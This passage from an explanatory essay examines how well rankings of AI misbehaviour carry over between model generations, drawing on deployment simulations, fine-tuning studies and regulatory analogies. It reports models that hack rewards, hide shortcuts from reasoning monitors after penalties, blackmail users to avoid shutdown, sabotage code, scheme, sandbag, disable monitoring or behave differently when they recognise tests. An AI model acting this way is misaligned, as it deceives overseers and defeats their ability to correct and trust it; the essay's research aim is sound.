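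In July 2026, OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, showed no calculator hacking. If the same is true in real use, the behaviour appeared, became the most common of its kind, declined, tripled and disappeared in less than a year. But given the earlier error, its absence from a simulation is weaker evidence than its absence from real replies would be.

### Changes while a model is in use

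Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates from week to week while each model was in service. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. The changes between models were larger only in the categories that varied most. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because the researchers had only two weeks of its data.

Some of this variation may come from users, who ask for different things at different times of year. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) and made other changes during the deployments. The researchers can't separate these causes.

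Changes in a model's behaviour during its deployment would matter to a panel because a table could go out of date before the developer replaces the model. Some of the apparent difference between two models could also come from which weeks were sampled. The previous-rate forecast depends on that choice too, since the average over a whole deployment may differ from the rate in its last fortnight. Williams and colleagues used long periods but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

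### Coding agents

The figures so far don't cover agents like the one sketched earlier, which maintains a company's code. OpenAI has tested such agents separately by replaying its own employees' coding tasks. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so a second AI model imitates the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time. When this second model had all the available information, an AI judge did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

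OpenAI grades misbehaviour in these tasks from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. The GPT-5.5 report put the level-3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the next simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside OpenAI found increases of a similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 tasks.

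A forecast that each of these three releases would misbehave at the same rate as the model before it would have been about right for the first, too low for the second and too high for the third. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its severity scale during this period. OpenAI's published figures are also overall rates, so for the agents that could do the most damage, they don't show whether the order of misbehaviours carried over, such as whether deleting data became more or less common than evading a monitor.

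### Rare failures and other developers

The evidence from ChatGPT comes from one developer over eight months. The four models belong to the same series, and the order might change more between less similar models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6. The grades also depend partly on a model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning could appear to have improved.

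The method can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A panel might rank such a failure first if it were harmful enough, but would have no estimate of its rate from either the simulation or the old record. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke rare failures.

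Outside researchers could use public conversations to apply the method to other developers' models, but their forecasts would be less accurate. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on the public WildChat dataset were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

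### Ranking before release and before training

The simulation needs a trained model to write the replies, so it can inform decisions made between training and release, such as which tests to run, which safeguards to add and whether to release the model. It comes too late for a developer still choosing the training data, or for a panel that needs months to build a difficult test.

A panel can make a previous-rate forecast before training begins, because the forecast needs only the old model's record. For ordinary conversations with OpenAI's models, this method would have ranked the most common misbehaviours in roughly the right order. But it can't predict a behaviour that no earlier model has shown. To foresee calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 existed, a panel would have had to work from the planned training rather than GPT-5's record.

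## Whether the causes of behaviour are more stable than the behaviour

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models forecast the next few months well, and governments wanted to use the same models to choose policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this would fail because a new policy changes the behaviour the model was fitted to. To compare policies, economists therefore need quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. If AI training had such quantities, a panel could use them to rank the behaviours of a model that doesn't exist yet.

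### Lucas's argument

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. In his explanation, suppliers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When prices rise faster than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their product and produce more. In simplified form:

output above trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

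Suppose k is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above its trend. An economist with data only from years when people expected 2% would conclude that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a percent. But if the government holds inflation at 4% to keep output high, people come to expect 4% and the gain disappears.

Even k can change with policy. In Lucas's model it is the product of two numbers, one of which shrinks when demand becomes more volatile, and policy can affect that volatility. The other reflects tastes and technology, such as how easily firms can store goods, and he expected it to be fairly stable over time and across economies at a similar level of development.

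Lucas accepted that the existing econometric models made good short-term forecasts, which he attributed to forecasters constantly refitting their equations. He denied that this success was any evidence that the models could predict the effects of a different policy. The previous-rate forecast for ChatGPT has much the same limitation. The order of misbehaviours carried over well between four successive models, but that doesn't show that it would hold under a kind of training OpenAI had not used before.

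The analogy isn't exact. People change their behaviour because they form expectations about the policy, whereas training changes a model directly. But in both cases, the old data depend on something the decision-maker is about to change.

Lucas also suggested estimating how behaviour depends on the policy rule. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the idea for machine-learned models of an economy. A model that keeps preferences and technology separate from the policy rule can predict the effect of a new rule by swapping it in. If a model is instead fitted to the combined result of all three, its predictions for a new rule will be biased. The equivalent for AI would be to train many models on different data and learn which data produce which behaviour.

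### Forecasting misbehaviour from training data

*Alignment Forecasting* describes an attempt at this by Chen Yueh-Han and three colleagues. They fine-tuned 17 models, which means training them further on a small dataset. They used 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, including the five propensities in the earlier sketch of an AI table. This gave them over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure mode clearly more common.

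Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure in one subject, such as sycophantic business advice or invented medical statistics. Six contain sound answers and serve as controls. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of post-training data, and most of these 16 have faulty examples mixed in.

The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with one misaligned answer among the four options, and had the models answer every question 20 times. They counted a failure mode as emerging if the number of misaligned answers rose by a statistically significant amount, and by more than it changed when the same model was trained on harmless data.

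Their forecaster has four inputs, all available before the fine-tuning:

- **Base rate:** how often the failure mode emerged in earlier runs with other models and datasets.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode, as scored by AI models that read it.
- **Broad push:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- **Prior rate:** how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

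A logistic regression turns these into a probability. It adds up the inputs with fitted weights to get a score s, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With each input measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is:

s = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × broad push − 0.19 × prior rate

If every input is average, the forecast is 12%. Raising the base rate by one standard deviation increases it to 27%. If instead coherence and broad push are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 48%. The minus sign on coherence doesn't mean that targeted data are safer, because coherence and broad push nearly always rise together (their correlation is 0.97) and the forecaster does just as well without coherence.

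The researchers fitted the forecaster to weaker models and other data, holding out the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine datasets for the test. They measured ranking accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The forecaster scored 0.801. Frontier models that read only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Three of them scored 0.72 to 0.76 when they were also given the results for weaker models trained on the same data. So a dataset's effects on weaker models help predict its effects on stronger ones, although the stronger models in this test are well behind the best models of late 2026.

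### The input closest to a rank

The base rate is the input most like an old ranking table. It puts the failure modes in an order without using any information about the new model or its training data. On its own it scores 0.713, better than every frontier model that the researchers prompted directly. The table shows how it compares with fuller versions of the forecaster. (The last row is slightly below 0.801 because the researchers fitted these versions to less data.)

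| Inputs | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within one dataset | AUROC within one failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior rate | 0.736 | 0.841 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.792 |

A panel has to predict which behaviours will get worse given some training data, and the middle column comes closest to testing that. The base rate alone scores 0.824, and reading the data adds nothing to the base rate and prior rate combined. The last column tests predictions of which datasets and models will produce a given failure. The base rate is useless for this because it is the same for every dataset, but reading the data helps a lot.

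This is some of the best evidence that a ranking made in advance can work, since the order came from weaker models and held up on stronger ones with new data. However, the order only reflects how easily each behaviour increases, and a behaviour that increases easily could still be rare or do little harm. The held-out datasets were also narrow, because the researchers put only two flaws into them, sycophancy and sandbagging.

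The researchers also found that the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in whether failures emerged during the training runs, the model for 19% and the failure mode for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets, and from noise in the labels. The base rate can still rank the failure modes well within one dataset, because differences between datasets don't affect that ranking. But because of that 40%, a panel that knew the training data and how other models had responded to it could still be wrong about the next model.

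In Lucas's terms, the dataset is the policy, and the base rate comes closest to staying constant when the policy changes. How stable it is outside these experiments is unknown. Every dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the models were trained to imitate them. Developers use far more data and also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The study did not test reinforcement learning.

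Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to behaviour in real conversations, too. The researchers used their forecaster to help flag examples in a set of ordinary chat data, then removed those examples and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. When an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with the fine-tuned model, it behaved no better, within the margin of error, than a version trained on all the data.

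### One training method, opposite effects

A base rate helps only if the next round of training affects the failure modes in roughly the same order as earlier rounds did. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a kind of training that increases one common failure and reduces another.

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across repeated attempts at the same prompt. It needs few human-written answers, because the model learns from its own. Related techniques, such as generating several answers and training on the best, have been used in post-training for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately made faulty. One version, activation consistency training, trains the network's internal activity to match between a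 plain question and the same question with a nudge towards misbehaviour.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change, activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55 points |
| Broad misalignment after narrow training | 72% | −17 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues in the data | 50% | +10 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +19 points |

If a model games its tests 70% of the time and agrees with users' wrong answers 30% of the time, the average changes in the last column would bring those rates to about 15% and 49%. One training decision would then have reversed the order of the two faults. This is an extrapolation, because each experimental model had only one of the faults.

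The likely explanation is that sycophancy is a very uniform behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot, from repeating the same question to guessing the test cases. Answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for consistency would then reinforce sycophancy and weaken reward hacking.

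This rule has exceptions, so a panel can't rely on it to predict how consistency training would reorder a table by measuring how uniform each behaviour is in the old model and moving the uniform ones up. In a small trial with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training appeared to make reward hacking worse. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had no ordinary post-training, but hardly changed (−0.2 points) in the versions that did. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with activation consistency training, in models that mostly answered plain questions honestly. The effect depends on what the model was already doing, so knowing the training method isn't enough to forecast it.

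### Imperfect scores

A panel might do better to look for causes that every developer's training shares. One candidate is that developers reward models using scores that only partly measure what they want. This has been true of every generation so far, and it is hard to see how that could change.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a theorem, adapting a result from economics about employees who neglect whatever their boss doesn't measure. A task has several qualities, each with a true value w. The evaluation gives a reward r to some of them and ignores the others. The model has limited effort to spend, and a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score drives its behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims. The distortion of a quality is

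D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

where r is zero for anything that the evaluation ignores. The lower D is, the more the model neglects that quality. The ignored qualities always come last, with D = 1 − λ, so some neglect is inevitable unless the evaluation covers everything.

The example below uses invented rewards for three equally valuable qualities (w = 1), with λ = 0.5. Between the two generations, the developer adds a check for admitting failure and puts less weight on accuracy.

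| Quality | Old reward | Old D | New reward | New D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Admitting failure | 0 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.10 |

The old model's worst problem is hiding its failures, and the new model's is inaccuracy. The cause is the same in both generations, but the ranking of the problems changed because the rewards changed. The theorem therefore guarantees that some form of reward hacking will recur, but it does not determine which form will matter most.

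A developer that knew the new rewards could calculate the new order before release, and perhaps before training. Wang and Huang point out that developers can often get these rewards from the reward model, the network that scores answers during training. The developer would still need experts to estimate the true values, and a trained model to estimate λ by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. An outside panel would rarely have access to any of this.

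The theory does predict that the number of things that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an agent can use, because each added tool can interact with the others. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give at least 15 qualities to check and 20 tools give at least 210. A developer that writes two checks per tool would cover at most 67% of these qualities with 5 tools and 19% with 20. A panel could reasonably rank reward hacking higher when a new agent gets many more tools, even before anyone has tested the agent.

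*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy, needless length, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the grader and many other faults to the same cause. The survey suggests that the type of score influences which fault appears. Human raters tend to reward a confident tone and neat formatting. Automatic checks of the final answer let a model guess and then make up the reasoning. AI judges pass on their own blind spots. If this is right, a developer that moves from human ratings to automatic checks should expect fabricated reasoning to rise relative to sycophancy.

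Wang and colleagues also propose an order in which exploits appear as models become more capable, from exploiting surface features of an answer, through fake reasoning and fooling the grader, to tampering with the tests themselves. This order would be very useful to a panel, but it is a hypothesis drawn from many separate studies, and capable models still show the simpler faults. Calculator hacking fits the broader pattern, since OpenAI's models presumably had imperfect rewards before GPT-5.1, yet this exploit was new. A panel that knew the general cause would not have known to add a row for it.

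### Narrow flaws and broad misbehaviour

Another candidate is emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced the effect in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, including two generations of Qwen. They also describe earlier work in which it appeared after models learned to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning. A panel therefore has a reason to rank reward hacking higher than its direct harm alone would justify, because it may also make other behaviours in the ranking worse.

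Flawed data also tend to raise many failure modes together. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the broad-push score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. If all failure modes rose by the same factor, their ranking would stay the same.

Li and colleagues found, however, that the effect varies greatly between prompts. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how close each was to the flawed training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation across individual prompts is probably weaker.

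The form of the data mattered as well as the content. When researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the share of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads most strongly to the same kind of task, such as tutoring, and that changing the topic matters less than changing the task. In most cases, retraining on good examples brought the misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. A developer's later post-training could therefore remove the effect before release.

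So emergent misalignment is a recurring tendency, and the training data determine where it shows up most. A panel could still use the distance measure before fine-tuning. Given a sample of suspect data and the model that a developer plans to fine-tune, the panel could estimate which kinds of request would produce the most misaligned responses. It couldn't do this for a new generation built from scratch until the developer had at least trained the underlying network.

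### Whether different models share an internal cause

A cause inside the network might be more stable than either the data or the behaviour. When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these for a misaligned model and for the original, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a "direction" that they can remove from the misaligned model's activations to see whether its behaviour improves. If the same direction appeared in every model, a developer could look for it in each new generation.

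There is fairly good evidence that the causes of behaviour are stable within one model and across similar kinds of flawed data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Of the five attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in each copy's misalignment, three were the same in all three copies. Restoring the original model's contribution at those five heads cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the finance copy and from 39% to 23% in the medical one.

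*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and argues that the fine-tuning draws on something the model already contained. According to the paper, earlier evidence could not establish this because researchers had found the direction by comparing a misaligned model with the same model before fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show that the direction had any such role beforehand.

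The pattern weakens when the data change. Li and colleagues compared directions from copies of one Olmo model trained on different data, using a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Bad medical and bad financial advice gave similar directions (0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code did not (−0.04). In the medical copy, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised them to 15.3%. A developer who reused an old direction to fix a new model could therefore make it worse.

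The evidence for a shared cause is even weaker across model families. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained small models from four families on the same insecure code. All four began to put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming, at rates of 37% to 66%, up from 3%, though unwanted code is a much milder fault than harmful advice.

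Syed then translated each model's direction into the other models' activations. In six of the 12 pairings, removing the translated direction clearly reduced the unwanted code. But random or unrelated directions of the same size worked about as well, so the improvement may have come simply from disturbing the network. Within a single model, random directions had almost no effect in three of the four families.

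Neither Li and colleagues nor Syed compared directions between two generations of the same family, the comparison that would matter most to a panel. Successive generations might have more in common than models from different companies do. For now, a developer would have to find the direction again in each new model, and probably for each kind of flawed data. Finding it requires a trained model that already misbehaves, so the method can help diagnose a fault but can't produce a ranking before training.

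## How acting on a ranking changes the behaviour and the tests

A ranking can be part of the reason the next model behaves differently from the last. If a panel ranks reward hacking first, the developer will probably write more tests for it, penalise it in post-training and hold back models that do badly. This is another case of Lucas's problem, because the ranking acts as a policy that changes the behaviour it was based on.

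### Training against the top of the table

Suppose a model hacks its rewards 100 times per 100,000 tasks and deceives users 60 times. The developer uses this ranking to choose what to train against first, and reduces reward hacking to 20. Deception now ranks first. Anyone who judged the original ranking only by whether its order stayed the same would count it as a failure, even though it helped the developer choose what to fix.

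Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. OpenAI has used findings from its simulated deployments to inform mitigations and release decisions. If a simulation predicts 200 cases per 100,000 and the real rate is 50 after the developer applies a fix, the forecast looks too high by a factor of four. Judging it fairly requires knowing what the developer changed in between.

Reactor designers also engineer out known dangers and then need a new ranking, as with the chromium-coated fuel cladding. A small test rig can mislead them about a full-sized plant, but testing doesn't change how water behaves. An AI developer who uses a test to train a model rewards the model for passing, and it may learn to pass while keeping the fault.

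*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also did badly on six tests of other misbehaviour, including sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. If the ranking had been based only on chat tests, these faults would have been ranked lower after the training, even though a company using the model to maintain its code would have been no safer.

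Researchers also change which behaviours they look for. In 2025 a much-discussed experiment found that models from several developers would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four more failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. A panel would want to add these to its ranking, but a longer list doesn't show whether the models have changed or researchers have looked in more places.

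### Google's misplaced penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The first two rows of the table set the starting level at 100.

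| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning never mentions | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The model wrote 61% less about hacking, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of it. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

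A panel that searched the reasoning for hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement. In the earlier example, reward hacking would fall from 100 to 39, below deception at 60, just as it would if the training had worked. If the solutions are a fair guide to the real rate, it would have risen to 126.

Counting the hacks that the model mentioned would have helped only a little. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, then 1,000 hacks at the start become 1,260 by the end. The model would have mentioned 888 of the original 1,000 and about 801 of the 1,260, so the number mentioned would still have fallen by about 10%. The number of words fell much further, presumably because the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. The panel would have had to check the solutions to see that the problem was getting worse.

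Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had seen something similar in 2025, when they deliberately penalised a model each time a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

This matters for more than reward hacking, because OpenAI's graders also rely partly on written reasoning. If developers train against what the reasoning reveals, the ranks that depend on it become less reliable with each generation. This will probably happen first to the behaviours at the top of the table, because developers train against those the most.

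### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI measured it by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests:

| Source of the conversations | Share that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
| Some traditional tests, such as SWE-Bench | Almost 100% |

The 5.4% is a false-alarm rate, since none of those conversations were tests. The simulation scored about the same, so GPT-5.2 apparently couldn't tell it from real use. The tests in the last row are mostly artificial examples. OpenAI points out that many of its traditional tests draw on real conversations and avoid this problem.

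Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. But if it does, the score on a test is

score = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of test questions that the model recognises, r₁ is how often it misbehaves when it recognises the test, and r₂ is how often it misbehaves otherwise. Suppose that two generations both misbehave 2% of the time when they recognise a test and 10% of the time when they don't. The older model recognises 20% of the questions and scores 8.4%. The newer one recognises 90% and scores 2.8%. The score has fallen by two-thirds, though both models would behave equally badly in real use.

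The order of behaviours can change in the same way, because some tests are easier to recognise than others. If the new model recognises most deception tests but few reward hacking tests, deception will appear to drop in the ranking. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, AI judges rated how much three sets of questions looked like tests. They rated harmful requests highest and questions about whether a model would seek extra resources lowest.

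Researchers disagree about whether such distortions are large in practice. The study cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests, which suggests that the problem will grow. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. However, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. That finding is less reassuring about models that recognise a test but don't mention it in their reasoning.

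A panel also can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes models look safer. The forum post *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that it sometimes made models act less safely, according to a commenter. One model concluded, "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios reduced sabotage. Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5, and the commenter asks whether the newer model was less well aligned or just better at spotting opportunities to scheme. A panel would have to answer that question before changing the models' ranks.

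### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for what goes wrong in these comparisons. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait that the test should measure, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of the scores. If two models have the same underlying tendency to deceive, their scores should have the same distribution, whichever generation they come from. In the simplest version, each answer is X = α + λξ + ε, where α is a baseline, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait and ε is noise. A fair comparison between two generations needs α and λ to be the same for both. (A weaker form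 of invariance requires only the same λ, which is not enough for comparing average scores.)

Sühr and colleagues mainly write about giving human intelligence and personality tests to AI models, but they also argue that one can't assume invariance between models, meaning that a test measures the same thing in each. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in each subject correctly. Its developer then trains it on legal texts, after which it gets 80% in law and 40% in chemistry. Its average over these questions rises to 74%, but few people would say that it has become more intelligent.

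Test questions that enter the training data break invariance more directly. Public tests end up on websites, where developers collect training text. Suppose a test for deception has 100 questions, and two model generations would both deceive on 30% of unfamiliar questions. If the newer model has learned the approved answers to 40 of the questions from its training data, it will deceive on 30% of the remaining 60, which is 18 questions. Its score falls from 30% to 18% although its tendency to deceive in new situations is the same. If hallucination stayed at 25% on a test that hadn't leaked, the panel would wrongly move deception below hallucination.

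A ranking makes this worse because researchers will write and publish the most tests for the highest-ranked behaviours, and developers have the most reason to train on similar questions. The tests for those behaviours are therefore likely to stop being informative first.

### An instrument for detecting drift

Even when a test still measures the same thing, a panel needs to know how much of a change in results is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 paper by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, adapts a laboratory routine of checking a scale by weighing the same object twice.

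In the null test, Kaplan has the same model answer every question twice and compares the two sets of answers. The model hasn't changed, so any difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of answers to questions about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A panel that changed a rank because of a 3-point difference could easily be reacting to noise.

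Each battery (a set of questions about one disposition) has about 30 questions, mostly in six different wordings. The smallest change a battery would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. For self-interest, this was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the right answer and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better AI judge would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. A change large enough to be detected in one row of a table could therefore be missed in another.

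Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on medical advice in which some or all of the correct answers had been replaced with subtly harmful ones. An early trial measured seven dimensions of behaviour in Qwen. After harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), which was not a clear change. But the score for declining unneeded resources and influence fell by about 18 points. When one of seven equally weighted scores falls by 18 points, the average falls by less than 3, and small rises in the other scores can offset even that. Keeping the scores separate is especially important in a panel meant to rank behaviours.

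Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest and this time measured a fall of 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out a result because it was large, since part of its size was probably luck. Similarly, the measured rate of whatever a panel ranks first would tend to fall the next time even if the developer had done nothing, and the developer might take credit for the improvement.

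Switching off Qwen's reasoning produced the most surprising result. The table shows how many percentage points the share of well-aligned answers on self-interest fell below that of the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice in training | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
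| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but far worse when it was off. Its measured internal activity had also moved most of the way towards that of the version trained only on harmful advice. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers when it doesn't reason first.

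Two generations tested at different reasoning settings can behave differently for reasons unrelated to their dispositions. An operator who shortens a model's reasoning to save money could also bring out a fault that did not appear in the panel's tests. Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models, with mostly one training run for each mixture, so the size of the effect in the most capable models is unknown.

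### Changes under an unchanged name

A panel would also like to use such an instrument on commercial models, which providers can update without changing the name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and reported figures of 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan considers this check the closest published counterpart to the null test.

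Kaplan's study did not test closed models or provider updates, but its results suggest a difficulty for customers who do. Scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Kaplan could run most of the models side by side on one server, but a customer of a commercial service can't do this, and usually can't rerun the old version after an update. A small change in score might therefore come from the provider's hardware or settings, and the customer couldn't check.

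### Measures that hold up better

Tests based on realistic use avoid some of these problems. The close match between 5.1% and 5.4% suggests that models behave in OpenAI's simulations much as they would with real users. OpenAI found further support for this when it searched the models' reasoning for explicit remarks about alignment tests and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight. Both searches gave similar results in simulated and real conversations.

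Realism is harder for agents because the simulation has to imitate their tools. In OpenAI's first attempt, simulated coding sessions passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they were indistinguishable from real sessions. Giving the simulator more information raised the figure to 49.5%. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in these simulations were then close to its rates in real use. Forecasts based on public conversations were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data. They still often came within a factor of about three of the real rate and picked the better of two models more often than chance.

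But realistic conversations don't solve the problem in Google's case. A model that has learned to keep its shortcuts out of its reasoning will also do so in real use, and a grader that relies on the reasoning will still miss them. To catch them, a panel needs evidence of what the model did, such as the finished code or a record of its tool use.

Fresh questions deal with leaks, and image recognition research provides good evidence for using them. Recht and colleagues (2019) recreated the test sets of two well-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The models' accuracy changed considerably on the new images, but their order stayed the same, and later researchers repeated the result in other settings. This suggests that a ranking can stay the same on new questions even when the scores change.

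Sühr and colleagues caution that some researchers have found cases where scores on the old and new tests were unrelated, or even moved in opposite directions, and that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. Successive AI generations are trained on different data. Like most AI studies, these rank models, not behaviours. Kaplan's second set of questions is closer to what a panel needs, because the fall in self-interest scores appeared again on questions written after the first result, but the set covered only a few dispositions.

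## Which parts of a ranking to redo when the model changes

A panel that rebuilt its whole ranking for every new model would soon fall behind. OpenAI put four models into ChatGPT in about eight months, and a single reactor exercise can take that long. The panel therefore has to decide which parts of the old ranking each change puts in doubt. Regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices already have rules for much the same decision.

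### Changes a reactor operator can make alone

Every American power reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. Operators keep replacing equipment and rewriting procedures for decades afterwards. A federal rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets them make a change without the NRC's prior approval if it does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria.

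Four of the criteria concern dangers that the report already covers. An operator needs approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to malfunction, or the consequences of either. Under two more criteria, the operator needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The operator also needs approval to exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or to depart from the report's method of analysis.

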